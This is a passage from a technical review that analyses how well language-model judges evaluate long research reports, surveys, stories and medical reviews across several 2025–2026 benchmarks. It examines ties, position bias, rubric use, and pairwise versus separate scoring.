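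GPT-5.2's rankings of survey content correlated negatively with the experts' rankings in all four settings, down to −0.43. Random rankings would average a correlation of about zero, so this result suggests a fault in the test. The cause may be the scale, since 1 is the best rank for a survey but a very low score for a research report.

### Why 50% is not the exact chance level

The random baseline of 50% that Chen and colleagues use is too high for research reports, because two equal scores from the judge count as an error whenever the experts preferred one report. If a judge ties a share $t$ of the pairs and guesses on the others, its expected accuracy is

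$$\frac{1-t}{2}$$

which is 35% when it ties three pairs in ten. This explains how average accuracy on RealDeepResearch could be 40.5% even though the judges' rankings had a positive correlation with the experts'.

Ties between the experts' scores can also lower the baseline. The paper's formula excludes pairs that the experts tied, but every accuracy figure for the medical reviews is a multiple of 1/180. There were 180 verdicts in total, so any tied pairs must have stayed in the calculation.

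VerifyBench has yet another baseline. If 60% of its worked answers were correct, a judge that accepted every answer would score 60%.

### What the rubrics improved

Ties also affect how to interpret the largest gain from a rubric, from 54.5% to 70.8% accuracy on DeepResearch Bench. Suppose a judge ties 30% of the pairs and is right on 78% of the others. With ties counted as wrong, its accuracy is 0.70 × 0.78, or 54.6%. Breaking those ties at random would raise its expected accuracy to 69.6% without making it any better at comparing reports.

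Something like this probably happened, because the plain prompt asks for one overall score from 0 to 10, while averaging the scores on a rubric's criteria breaks most ties. Chen and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1 and doesn't treat every tie as an error. With the rubric, the average correlation over the eight configurations rose only from 0.47 to 0.51 on DeepResearch Bench. On RealDeepResearch, it fell from 0.30 to 0.29 while accuracy rose from 40.5% to 47.8%.

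GPT-4o-mini is the clearest example. With the plain prompt, its accuracy on DeepResearch Bench was only 38.0%, but the correlation was 0.40, so it must have given many pairs of reports the same score. With a rubric, its accuracy rose to 69.0% and the correlation to 0.46. The correlation is undefined when a judge gives all four reports on a question the same score. If Chen and colleagues dropped those questions, the correlations with the plain prompt are slightly too high.

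With a rubric, all eight configurations scored between 69.0% and 72.0% on DeepResearch Bench, close to the 71.3% that Du and colleagues found for RACE on the same reports. Surprisingly, a small model from 2024 did as well as much newer ones. The reports may partly explain this, since experts had no detectable common ranking on 13 of the 50 tasks. If no judge can beat a coin flip on those tasks, the highest accuracy to expect is about 87%. That is still well above 72%, so the judges probably also share some errors.

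RealDeepResearch was harder for every configuration. Chen and colleagues suggest that realistic document structure and the use of two languages may be responsible. Two other features of the dataset could matter. A judge that receives only text can't see the layout and figures that annotators scored under presentation. If the researchers compared all 16 documents on a task with each other, then in a fifth of the 120 pairs both documents came from the same system answering two versions of one request. Such pairs are probably close, and the annotators' scores are least reliable on close pairs.

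### Order swaps on stories and medical reviews

LongJudgeBench also reports how often a judge picks the same position after the two texts are swapped. Chen and colleagues measured this with the plain prompt on creative writing and medical reviews. The test can't be applied to the benchmark's deep research reports, because judges score those one at a time.

| Judge | Inconsistent, creative writing | Accuracy on the other creative pairs | Inconsistent, medical reviews |
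|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 57% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 16.0% | 64% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 61% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 21.3% | 68% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 65% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 72% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 55% | 48.9% |

The accuracy column can be calculated from the published results because each inconsistent pair earns half a point. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave inconsistent verdicts on 163 of the 263 creative-writing pairs, so its overall accuracy of 58.4% implies that it was right on 72 of the other 100. Kimi-K2.6 was by far the most consistent judge on creative writing but was right on only 57% of its consistent pairs. A user willing to leave most pairs undecided would do better with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

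As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains, a judge that ignores position and always names a winner should contradict itself on at most half of the pairs on average. The rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on creative writing are well above that limit, so position must have influenced their verdicts. On the medical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 50 of 90 pairs (55.6%), which is too close to half to prove that position influenced it. Lower rates don't rule out an effect of position, particularly at temperature 0, where random variation should be small.

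Eleven professional evaluators scored the creative pieces from 0 to 3 after eight hours of training with the rubric. The dataset keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least one point, so the pairs were not especially close by human standards. The two pieces in each pair are similar in length. GPT-4o-mini still picked the same position twice on nearly four in five pairs.

The medical pairs are probably much closer to research reports than the other pairs in the order-swap test. They come from an early version of a dataset that Xie, Su and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSyn*, have since expanded to 422 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. An AI system gets a clinical question and rules about which studies count as evidence, searches a collection of medical articles, and writes a review.

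Two of the three comparisons in MA are between versions of one system that differ only in whether they search by keyword or by meaning. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that six small judges showed position bias mostly on close pairs of short texts, and the logistic model of position bias predicts the same pattern. Close pairs would also help explain why the judges' accuracy on the medical reviews was near 50% in every setting. With only 90 pairs, each judge's accuracy has a standard error of up to five points.

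### Length within each dataset

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges become less accurate as documents get longer. They used the plain prompt with four of the stronger judges, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. They sorted the items in each dataset by length, divided them into four equal-sized groups, and calculated accuracy for each group. When an item was a pair of texts, they used the average of the two lengths.

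Accuracy generally fell as documents got longer on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench, all four judges were most accurate in the second-shortest group. The medical reviews showed no clear pattern, and on creative writing some judges were more accurate on the longer pieces.

These results don't isolate the effect of length. In SurGE, the length of a pair depends heavily on who wrote the two surveys. Each topic has a human survey of about 23,000 tokens, two automated surveys of about 42,000 and 47,000, and a survey of about 2,000 from a basic retrieval system. The shortest pairs mostly match the human survey with the basic one, which should be easy to judge. The longest mostly match the two automated surveys, which should be harder to judge even if they were short.

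The falling accuracy on VerifyBench could have a similar cause, because difficult problems tend to need longer answers. Some datasets also have small groups. Each group of medical reviews contains only 22 or 23 distinct pairs, so the standard error can exceed ten points. A better test would hold the content constant, for example by adding accurate but irrelevant chapters to one set of reports and checking whether the judge still ranked them in the same order.

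The analysis also does not measure length bias. A pair of texts with 2,000 and 18,000 tokens has the same average length as a pair with 10,000 each, but the judge can favor a longer text only in the first pair.

### Two reports that Qwen3-Max overrated

In one of the two failures Chen and colleagues describe in detail, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a quantum chemistry program. The user was studying a catalyst made of single metal atoms and didn't know how the molecule would be oriented. An electric field has a direction, so the answer needed to explain how to choose that direction when the orientation is uncertain.

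The report, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the commands for adding a field in Gaussian, a different program called VASP, and other general topics, but gave only a few sentences to the question of direction. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, and the experts scored it 5.87. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge treated broad coverage as an answer.

The other failure involved two Anthropic technologies that both use streaming over the web but do different jobs. The user asked how Streamable HTTP, a way for AI applications to exchange messages with outside tools, works in practice. The report, about 14,000 tokens long, mainly described how Anthropic's Messages API sends a model's answer to a program piece by piece as the model writes it. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same thing and gave the report 8.85, compared with 5.37 from the experts.

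A rubric could catch the first error if it included an item on whether the report explains how to set the field's direction. It would help less with the second, because a judge that confuses the two technologies would probably also mark "explains Streamable HTTP" as satisfied. That judge needs the official documentation or a reference answer that distinguishes the two.

A rubric might not catch the first error either. Scores such as 9.26 and 8.85 look like weighted averages over several criteria, so Qwen3-Max may have been using a rubric when it made these mistakes.

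Chen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such errors occur. A high score alone doesn't make a ranking wrong, since Qwen3-Max could still have ranked the reports on electric fields correctly if it had given the others more than 9.26. But the scores would mislead a user who relied on them to decide whether a report was good enough.

### Overflow and refusals

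Sometimes a judge produced no usable verdict because the prompt was longer than the model could accept, especially when it included both a rubric and reference material. The four surveys on a SurGE topic contain about 115,000 tokens on average before anything else goes into the prompt. In other cases the model refused for safety reasons, mostly on RealDeepResearch questions about criminal law.

Chen and colleagues count these failures as errors. That makes sense when choosing a judge to deploy, because a judge that returns nothing is no help, but it makes accuracy a poor measure of how well a model judges the texts it does read. When judges score reports separately, each missing score affects every pair that includes that report. If a judge fails on 10% of reports at random, it has both scores for only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the pairs. If it is right on 70% of those pairs, its accuracy is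 57%.

The failures occurred mostly in a few combinations of model, setting and dataset, so they can't explain the low accuracy everywhere. They may explain part of the drop in accuracy on survey structure, from 60.9% with reference material alone to 48.7% when the prompt also contained a rubric.

### Results with newer judges

Several stronger models have appeared since Chen and colleagues ran these tests. The largest set of order-swap tests on newer judges is in *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), but its texts are only about 1,050 words long. Each of its 1,858 pairs contains an experiment design from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with one flaw added. The edit typically changes 2% of the text. The judge sees each pair in both orders and has to pick the sounder design each time.

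Claude Opus 5 picked the original in both orders on 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The next table shows how often other judges picked the same position twice, and so were right in only one order.

| Judge | Same position picked twice |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.4% |
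| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9% |

GPT-5.2 was much more consistent here than in LongJudgeBench. Ebadian and colleagues ran it with high reasoning effort, which may explain some of the difference, but the texts and the task also changed. The newer judges are generally better but still not stable, and Claude Opus 4.6 is about as inconsistent as GPT-5.2 was on creative writing. These inconsistency rates are probably somewhat high for designs of this kind, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models had solved in both orders.

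Ebadian and colleagues also looked at the pairs that a judge got right in only one order, and had Claude Opus 4.7 check whether the judge's reasoning in that order identified the added flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, its reasoning did so in 92.0% of cases, so its correct verdicts were rarely lucky guesses. It usually found the flaw in one order but missed or excused it in the other.

Scoring each design separately removes the order effect, but every model was 4 to 19 points less accurate that way. With separate scoring, Claude Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, counting each tie as half.

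Huang and colleagues used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score full research reports against checklists, then compared its scores with independent expert assessments. The 72 reports were written by six systems on 12 questions. The average Spearman correlation was between 0.78 and 0.83 on the three dimensions they tested, compared with 0.51 for rubric judging on DeepResearch Bench. Twelve questions are a small sample, and the six systems may have differed more in quality than those on DeepResearch Bench. But the result suggests that using hundreds of specific criteria can matter more than using a newer model.

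In two legal studies, language models agreed closely with humans on narrow questions. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) had models judge whether legal research answers met individual rubric items, and their agreement with experts had a kappa of 0.726 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.715 for GPT-5.4. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched 96% to 98% of the human labels for whether an element occurred in the text. But the highest correlation between a model's ranking and the human ranking was only 0.33, for GPT-5.5.

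Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, found a similar split on short advice. Given an answer key, four recent models agreed that one system had answered all 20 questions correctly. They disagreed widely when they compared the quality of that system's advice with a plain model's. The system's share of the preferences ranged from 17% with GPT-5.6 as judge to 61% with DeepSeek V4, though the comparison covered only six prompts for each of four experts.

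## Judging by the wrong criteria

Liu and colleagues built DeepResearch RewardBench, a collection of reports similar in length and score. They found that when judges picked the wrong report, they had most often applied criteria other than the rubric's. Judges were also far more accurate when they compared reports directly than when they scored each one alone.

### Building the groups of reports

The questions come from DeepResearch Bench and from *ResearcherBench*, for which Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gathered 65 questions about AI research from laboratory discussions, interviews and forums. The reports come from 19 families of research systems and language models with web search. Liu and colleagues sorted them in five steps:

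1. A model scores each report by its benchmark's own method. DeepResearch Bench uses RACE. ResearcherBench uses o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide which items of an expert-designed rubric a report covers. The score is the weighted share of items covered.
2. Reports on the same question form groups of two, three or four. A group stays in only if at least three of the four RACE dimensions follow the overall order or, for ResearcherBench, if a second model's scores agree with o3-mini's.
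3. The reports in a group must be within 10% of each other in length, not counting web addresses.
4. The top and bottom scores can differ by at most 10 points out of 100 under RACE, and by at most 30 on ResearcherBench.
5. Three annotators, who have doctorates or are studying for them, rank the reports and discuss their disagreements.

This left 160 pairs, 138 triplets and 33 quadruplets. Most of the reports are 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, shorter than those in LongJudgeBench.

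Reports in the same group are not always as close as the limits suggest. Under RACE a gap of ten points is large, since a score of 40 means the judge rated the report a third below the reference. The length filter also seems to have failed at least once, because one of the published examples pairs a report with one four times as long. The paper describes each group as a unique research task, but the two benchmarks contain only 165 questions in total. Many groups must therefore share a question, so the results are less certain than they would be with 331 independent groups.

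### Choosing from two, three or four reports

Liu and colleagues tested 19 models. Some were ordinary language models acting as judges, and most of the others were reward models, which developers train to give a text a single score. The table shows five of the judges and the best reward model.

| Model | Better of two | Best of three | Three in order | Best of four | Four in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
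| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 47.1% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 87.5% | 79.7% | 61.6% | 66.7% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 70.3% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0% | 62.3% | 42.8% | 54.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | 66.3% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 72.7% | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 4.2% |

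GPT-4.1 was the best judge of pairs but ranked only 11 of the 33 quadruplets correctly, while Qwen3 ranked 20 correctly. Qwen3 ranked the same reports, so the difference can't be explained by four reports being harder to rank than two. GPT-4.1 may be more likely to mix up several long texts. It also helped score some of the ResearcherBench reports at an early stage, which may have raised its result on pairs.

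Gemini and Qwen3 picked the best of three reports more often than the better of two, even though a random guess is less likely to be right with three. The triplets must therefore be easier to judge than the pairs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adding a third report.

Changing the order of the reports in the prompt moved the judges' results by up to 7 percentage points. For the largest shift, at least 7% of the verdicts must have changed, and probably more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

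### What went wrong in 52 verdicts

Liu and colleagues read and classified 52 wrong verdicts by Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 20 hard cases. They also had a language model classify every wrong verdict by these judges in the same way.

| Cause | 52 verdicts, by hand | All wrong verdicts, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria other than the rubric's | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Gap in the judge's knowledge | 7.7% | 12.1% |
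| Overlooked citation faults | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| Preference for structure or length | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| Other | 13.5% | 12.1% |

Each 7.7% represents only four verdicts. The 13.5% represents seven verdicts for which Gemini gave no reasoning, so their causes are unknown.

The two columns agree well, but they probably include some of the same verdicts. The three judges got 91 pairs wrong between them, and every percentage in the last column is consistent with a total of 91. If the model classified those 91 verdicts, more than half of them may be the ones Liu and colleagues had already read.

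In the published example, Qwen3 made a knowledge error when judging two reports on Chinese films. Both reports gave the box office of *Nezha 2* as 154.46 *yi* yuan, where one *yi* is 100 million. Qwen3 read *yi* as "billion" and concluded that the first report had invented the figure, but it did not object to the same figure in the second.

In the citation example, one report on lifelong learning in neural networks had 40 real references and the other had none. Gemini preferred the second for its specific details, such as a 60.82% reduction in power use, while acknowledging that the citations might not be real.

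In the example of a preference for structure, DeepSeek-V3 judged reports on the same Streamable HTTP question that misled Qwen3-Max in LongJudgeBench. The report with the higher RACE score was short and cited the official specification, but DeepSeek-V3 chose a much longer one for its diagrams, code and performance figures, which came from a single blog.

Most of the knowledge errors came from Qwen3 and most of the structural ones from DeepSeek-V3, so a panel of different judges could outvote many of them. All three judges departed from the rubric at about the same rate, so a panel would not help much with those departures.

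### Distillation or reinforcement learning

In the main example of a departure from the rubric, the question was how reinforcement learning techniques for small language models compare with distillation. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In *reinforcement learning*, the small model tries tasks itself and gets a reward for doing well. GPT-4o with web search wrote report A, and Perplexity wrote report B. The next table shows shortened rubric items and o3-mini's verdicts.

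| Rubric item | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Experiments in which reinforcement learning helps small models | 2 | no | yes |
| 2. Why distillation works better | 3 | yes | no |
| 3. Training in several stages | 2 | no | no |
| 4. Self-improvement that extends the length of reasoning | 2 | no | no |
| 5. Limited capacity of small models | 2 | yes | yes |
| 6. Advantage of passing on ready-made reasoning patterns | 2 | yes | no |
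| 7. Industry examples of distillation | 2 | no | no |
| 8. How model size affects the choice | 2 | yes | yes |
| 9. How distillation avoids the cost and instability of reinforcement learning | 1 | yes | no |
| Total | 18 | 10 | 6 |

Report A scores 10/18 on the rubric and report B scores 6/18, but all three judges chose report B. They cited its recent sources and its concrete results, including a rise from 63% to 80% on a mathematics test. The rubric gives two points for experiments of this kind and none for recent sources.

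Items 2, 6 and 9 decide the outcome, and all three give points for arguing that distillation is better. Without them, report B would win by 6 points to 4. Report B compared the two methods evenly, but o3-mini gave it no credit on item 2 because it never explained why distillation is superior. A reader who didn't already favor distillation might find report B more useful.

### Is a departure from the rubric a mistake?

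The judges in this test did not see the rubric. They had to work out for themselves what makes a report good, and Liu and colleagues counted it as an error when a judge's criteria differed from the rubric's. One of the remedies they propose is to put the rubric's points in the judge's prompt. That is sensible if the rubric reflects what the user wants, but a judge that departs from a rubric it was not shown has not violated any instruction.

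The ResearcherBench rubric also leaves out citations, which most readers care about. Xu, Lu and colleagues measure them separately. OpenAI's system had the highest rubric score, 0.70, but gave a source for only 34% of its factual claims, while another system gave sources for 68% and scored 0.47. A judge that rewards good sourcing will therefore often disagree with the rubric. Liu and colleagues' classification also treats sourcing inconsistently. They fault the judges for rewarding sources in the distillation example, but fault Gemini for overlooking missing sources in the lifelong learning example.

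The labels contain errors because they start from other language models' scores. Xu, Lu and colleagues checked o3-mini against experts on only ten reports and found that it was right on about 75% of rubric items. If each of the 18 verdicts in the distillation table independently had a one-in-four chance of being wrong, report B would deserve the higher score about a quarter of the time. The second model's scores and the human review should lower that risk.

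It is hard to say how much the review reduces the number of wrong labels. The annotators first agreed 63% of the time, and about 85% after discussion. Liu and colleagues discarded groups on which the annotators could not reach a consensus. They also write that they removed cases where human and model assessments "diverged completely". This should catch every reversed label in a pair. In a quadruplet, two reports could be in the wrong order without the rankings diverging completely, which may partly explain the low scores for ranking four reports. The annotators also based their comparisons on the rubrics, so their review could catch a misapplied rubric but not one with the wrong criteria.

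The 20 hard cases give another reason for doubt. If at least two of the three judges were wrong on every case, and they gave 52 wrong verdicts in total, then all three were wrong on 12 cases. If each judge misjudged about 19% of pairs and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on about one pair in 160. Some pairs are harder than others and the judges probably share biases, both of which make shared errors more common, but a few of the 12 may also have the wrong label.

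The 63.5% therefore measures how often, in hard cases, these judges disagreed with the rubrics because they applied their own criteria. A reader who had to use the report would consider only some of those verdicts mistakes.

### Why comparison beat separate scoring

On the same pairs, comparing the reports was 24.8 percentage points more accurate on average than scoring them separately. The advantage was 26.0 points on triplets and 28.4 on quadruplets. Liu and colleagues attribute this advantage to separate scores clustering at 80 and 85, which causes ties and sometimes reversals.

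Qwen3-Instruct, for example, was right on 81.3% of pairs when it compared reports and 52.5% when it scored them. If ties on 35% of the pairs caused the whole difference, breaking those ties at random would cut comparison's advantage from 29 points to 11.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. When GPT-5 scored the answers separately, it could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it compared the answers directly, it called a tie on 3.9%. Even with half credit for ties, accuracy was 60.5% for separate scores and 80.6% for direct comparison. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favored one answer, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could detect differences that its scores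 didn't show.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar result for a very different task, judging descriptions of simulated landings. Both judges did better when comparing descriptions than when scoring them, again with half credit for ties. The judge that was better at comparing was worse at scoring, because it gave equal scores to half of its pairs.

Market reports are closer to the texts in question. In *MARGEN*, Koshkin, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 20 reports that the same model had written. When it rated each report on its own, its scores for overall quality all fell between 6.5 and 8.25 out of 10, and their correlation with scores from pairwise comparison was only 0.43. The narrow range may be partly justified, since all the reports came from one system and the same prompt. The pairwise scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the average scores of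 two human reviewers, but with 20 reports, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Comparing texts did not always work better than scoring them separately when there were more than two. In one of Landesberg's tests, GPT-5 chose the best of four answers to each of 40 prompts. Separate scoring achieved 79.8% of the possible gain over a random choice, while comparing all six pairs achieved 68.6% and used twice as many tokens. Separate scoring also did better with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, by 26.2% to 12.3%. But comparison did better, by 51.3% to 20.7%, in a test on 3,741 prompts that had only some of the possible comparisons. The evidence for comparison is therefore stronger for choosing between two texts than for choosing among four.

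### An advantage that recalibration removed

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found that GPT-4o-mini ranked conference papers no better by comparing them in pairs than by rating each one from 1 to 10. The model judged 232 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. For the paired comparisons, an Elo formula, the kind used to rate chess players, turned wins and losses into scores. The rank correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.422 for direct rating and 0.410 for Elo.

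Elo at first looked much better than direct rating for deciding which papers to accept. Huang and Zhou counted a score of 6 or more as an acceptance. Of the papers that human reviewers scored below 6, Elo rejected 66.4%. Direct rating rejected only 4.3%, because GPT-4o-mini had given nearly every paper a 6, 7 or 8.

They then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's cutoff so that it rejected the same share of papers as the human scores did, 59.5%. The results reversed:

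| Method | Kappa with cutoff at 6 | Kappa with adjusted cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Elo | 0.076 | 0.079 |

Direct rating also needed only 24% as many calls to the model. Neither method was good enough to use alone, since rejecting every paper would have been more accurate than either.

This doesn't contradict the result on research reports, because the two studies gave the judge different tasks. Moving a cutoff corrects scores that are all too high, but as Landesberg points out, neither that nor any other adjustment that keeps the scores in order can separate two reports that both scored 85. Ties were also common among the papers. Direct rating gave 87 of the 232 the same top score, so choosing the best of those 87 could only have been a guess. Such ties lower a method's rank correlation less than they lower its accuracy as Liu and colleagues measure it.

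Repeated scoring can also break ties. Comparing the 232 papers took five calls per paper. When Huang and Zhou used the same number of calls for direct ratings and averaged the results, the correlation rose to 0.482, above Elo's 0.410. For a single pair of reports, though, one comparison requires the model to read about as much text as two separate scores, so Liu and colleagues did not give comparison more computation than scoring.

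The study is a limited guide to judging reports. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and it read abstracts rather than full texts. Huang and Zhou also updated the Elo scores after each comparison, so the scores depend on the order of the comparisons. They note that fitting all the comparisons at once would give a better estimate.

### When comparison exaggerates small differences

Comparing answers can also make a judge more responsive to things that shouldn't matter. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four open-weight models as judges. After a judge had chosen between two MT-Bench answers, another model rewrote the rejected one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The judge then evaluated the pair again. Its preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers, but in only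 9% when it scored them separately.

A second test used pairs of answers that followed all of their formatting instructions, so they were equally good by the stated criterion. The models gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly, although the prompt allowed ties. Yagubyan found something similar in two small OpenAI models. The models gave the two sets of answers average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet still picked winners when they compared the answers.

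A judge should often declare ties between equally good answers, but a judge that gave every answer the same score would do so too. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also tested both methods on pairs in which one answer followed every instruction and the other broke one, two or three. Direct comparison and separate scoring both usually identified the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer sound more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scoring hardly changed.

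Formatting instructions are unusually easy to check without comparing responses, unlike the quality of a research report. This may be why separate scoring did well in this test and badly on DeepResearch RewardBench. The two results are compatible because comparison helps a judge notice small differences, including differences in tone. This may explain some of the departures from the rubric that Liu and colleagues found, since all 52 verdicts came from comparisons.

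The 35% may overstate the effect of style. Rewriting can make an answer clearer as well as more assertive, and the MT-Bench test had no neutral rewrite as a control. The answers were also short, and none of the four judges was a recent model. A test on research reports would need two versions of the same report that differ only in tone, plus a neutral rewrite.

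## Detecting faults of reasoning and evidence

A judge can prefer the same report as an expert without detecting a false step in the argument. *Time to REFLECT* uses planted faults to test whether judges detect such errors. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) instead asked people which of two reports was better argued, and trained a judge to make the same comparison.

### Planting one fault

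REFLECT, the benchmark in *Time to REFLECT*, uses final reports and work records. A work record contains a research system's searches, search results and notes. To make each pair of original and edited texts, the researchers chose a type of fault and a passage, checked that the passage did not already have that fault, and had a language model rewrite the passage to introduce it. The rest of the text stayed the same, so any other faults in the original are also in the edited copy.

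| Text | Pairs | Some of the planted faults |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in work records | 140 | Repeating an earlier search, inventing a finding, leaving out evidence |
| Tool use in work records | 132 | Choosing the wrong tool, searching for the wrong name or year, citing the wrong source |
| Final reports | 200 | False or unsupported claims, contradictions, missing topics, poor wording |

One original report discusses how to route vehicles through congested streets. It recommends travel times that vary with the time of day if congestion is predictable, and travel times that respond to traffic if the fleet adds to the congestion. The edit swaps the two recommendations. The sentence still reads smoothly, but an operator who followed it would ignore the congestion its own vehicles cause.

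Two annotators with graduate-level expertise in language processing checked that, in every pair, the edited copy contained the intended fault, the original did not, and the edit had introduced no other major fault. Their kappa for agreement was 0.86, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

Some of the edits still have side effects. One published example inserts an invented statistic about taxpayers into the middle of the phrase "U.S. federal taxes", which leaves two broken sentences. A judge could give the edited text a lower score for its grammar without detecting the invented statistic.

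Planted faults can also be much smaller than natural ones. The researchers also examined unedited reports to check that their fault categories matched real failures. One report, on Canada's policy on autonomous weapons, began as a clear analysis and ended in strings of repeated words. Judges would presumably catch that more easily than a swapped recommendation, so their results on REFLECT don't show what share of natural faults they would catch.

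### Why a rate below 50% can beat guessing

In the main experiment, each judge scored the original and the edited copy separately. A judge succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
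| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The best results were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for final reports. No judge led in all three. With 200 reports, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the top two judges on final reports are effectively tied.

Because a tie counts as a failure, 50% is the wrong chance level. Little can be learned from a rate of 47.5% alone, as an example with two hypothetical judges shows.

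| Judge | Original scores higher | Tie | Edited copy scores higher | Original preferred when scores differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 47.5% | 42.5% | 10.0% | 83% |
| Q | 47.5% | 5.0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Judge P often notices the fault and seldom prefers the faulty copy. Judge Q's scores are unrelated to the fault. The published rates don't separate these two cases, so they don't strictly measure detection. They include cases where a judge preferred the sound copy by chance, and may leave out faults that a judge noticed but did not penalize.

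### Should one fault lower the score?

How much a score should fall depends on the fault. If the €4 million saving in the report on the town's buses comes from comparing unequal periods, the main recommendation may be wrong and the score should fall. But one REFLECT edit only changes "admits" to "admit" in a sentence about differential equations. A sensible reader might give both versions the same grade, which REFLECT would count as a failure.

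GPT-5.4 scored the original higher on 36.7% of the pairs with faults of expression and on 33.7% of those with faults of fact or evidence. If most faults of expression are as slight as the one in the example, the original probably scored higher in some of those pairs by luck. It is also worrying that faults of fact or evidence did not lower the scores more often.

Coarse scores make the problem worse. To score a whole work record with a rubric, the judge rates four qualities from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, and the final score is their average. If the judge's estimate of coherence drops from 4.3 to 3.8, it will print a 4 both times. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, might reveal such drops.

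The severity of a fault matters less when many reports are being ranked on a leaderboard than when a town council is relying on one report to buy buses. The council needs a list of faults and an explanation of how each affects the conclusion, which a slightly lower score doesn't provide.

### Whole reports and single passages

REFLECT also compared holistic judging with fine-grained judging of single passages in reports and single steps in work records. The next table shows the results with a rubric. For work records, it includes only those with planted faults of reasoning.

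| Judge | Whole report | Passage of a report | Whole work record | Step of a work record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 56.9% | 24.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 55.3% | 37.1% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 34.0% | 0.7% | 20.0% |

Fine-grained judging did better in every comparison, with or without a rubric. Even Qwen3-32B, which never gave an original work record the higher score, could recognize some of the same faults in single steps.

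These gains probably overstate how much a user would benefit. In the prompt for work records, the judge reads the steps so far and scores only the next one. If the comparison covers only the edited step, as the prompt suggests, the researchers have already located the fault for the judge. A user who doesn't know where the fault is would need a score for every passage, and averaging those scores would hide the fault again.

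Suppose a report has 30 passages, the fault lowers the score of one passage by a point, and every score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the judge scores only the two versions of the faulty passage, the original gets the higher score with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{0.5\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.92$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the user instead compares the average scores of all 30 passages, the probability falls to

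$$\Phi\left(\frac{1/30}{0.5\sqrt{2/30}}\right) = 0.60$$

Looking at the lowest scores would work better than averaging. But even if 30 passages were equally good, the lowest score would fall about a point below the average by chance, so the judge should score the lowest passages again.

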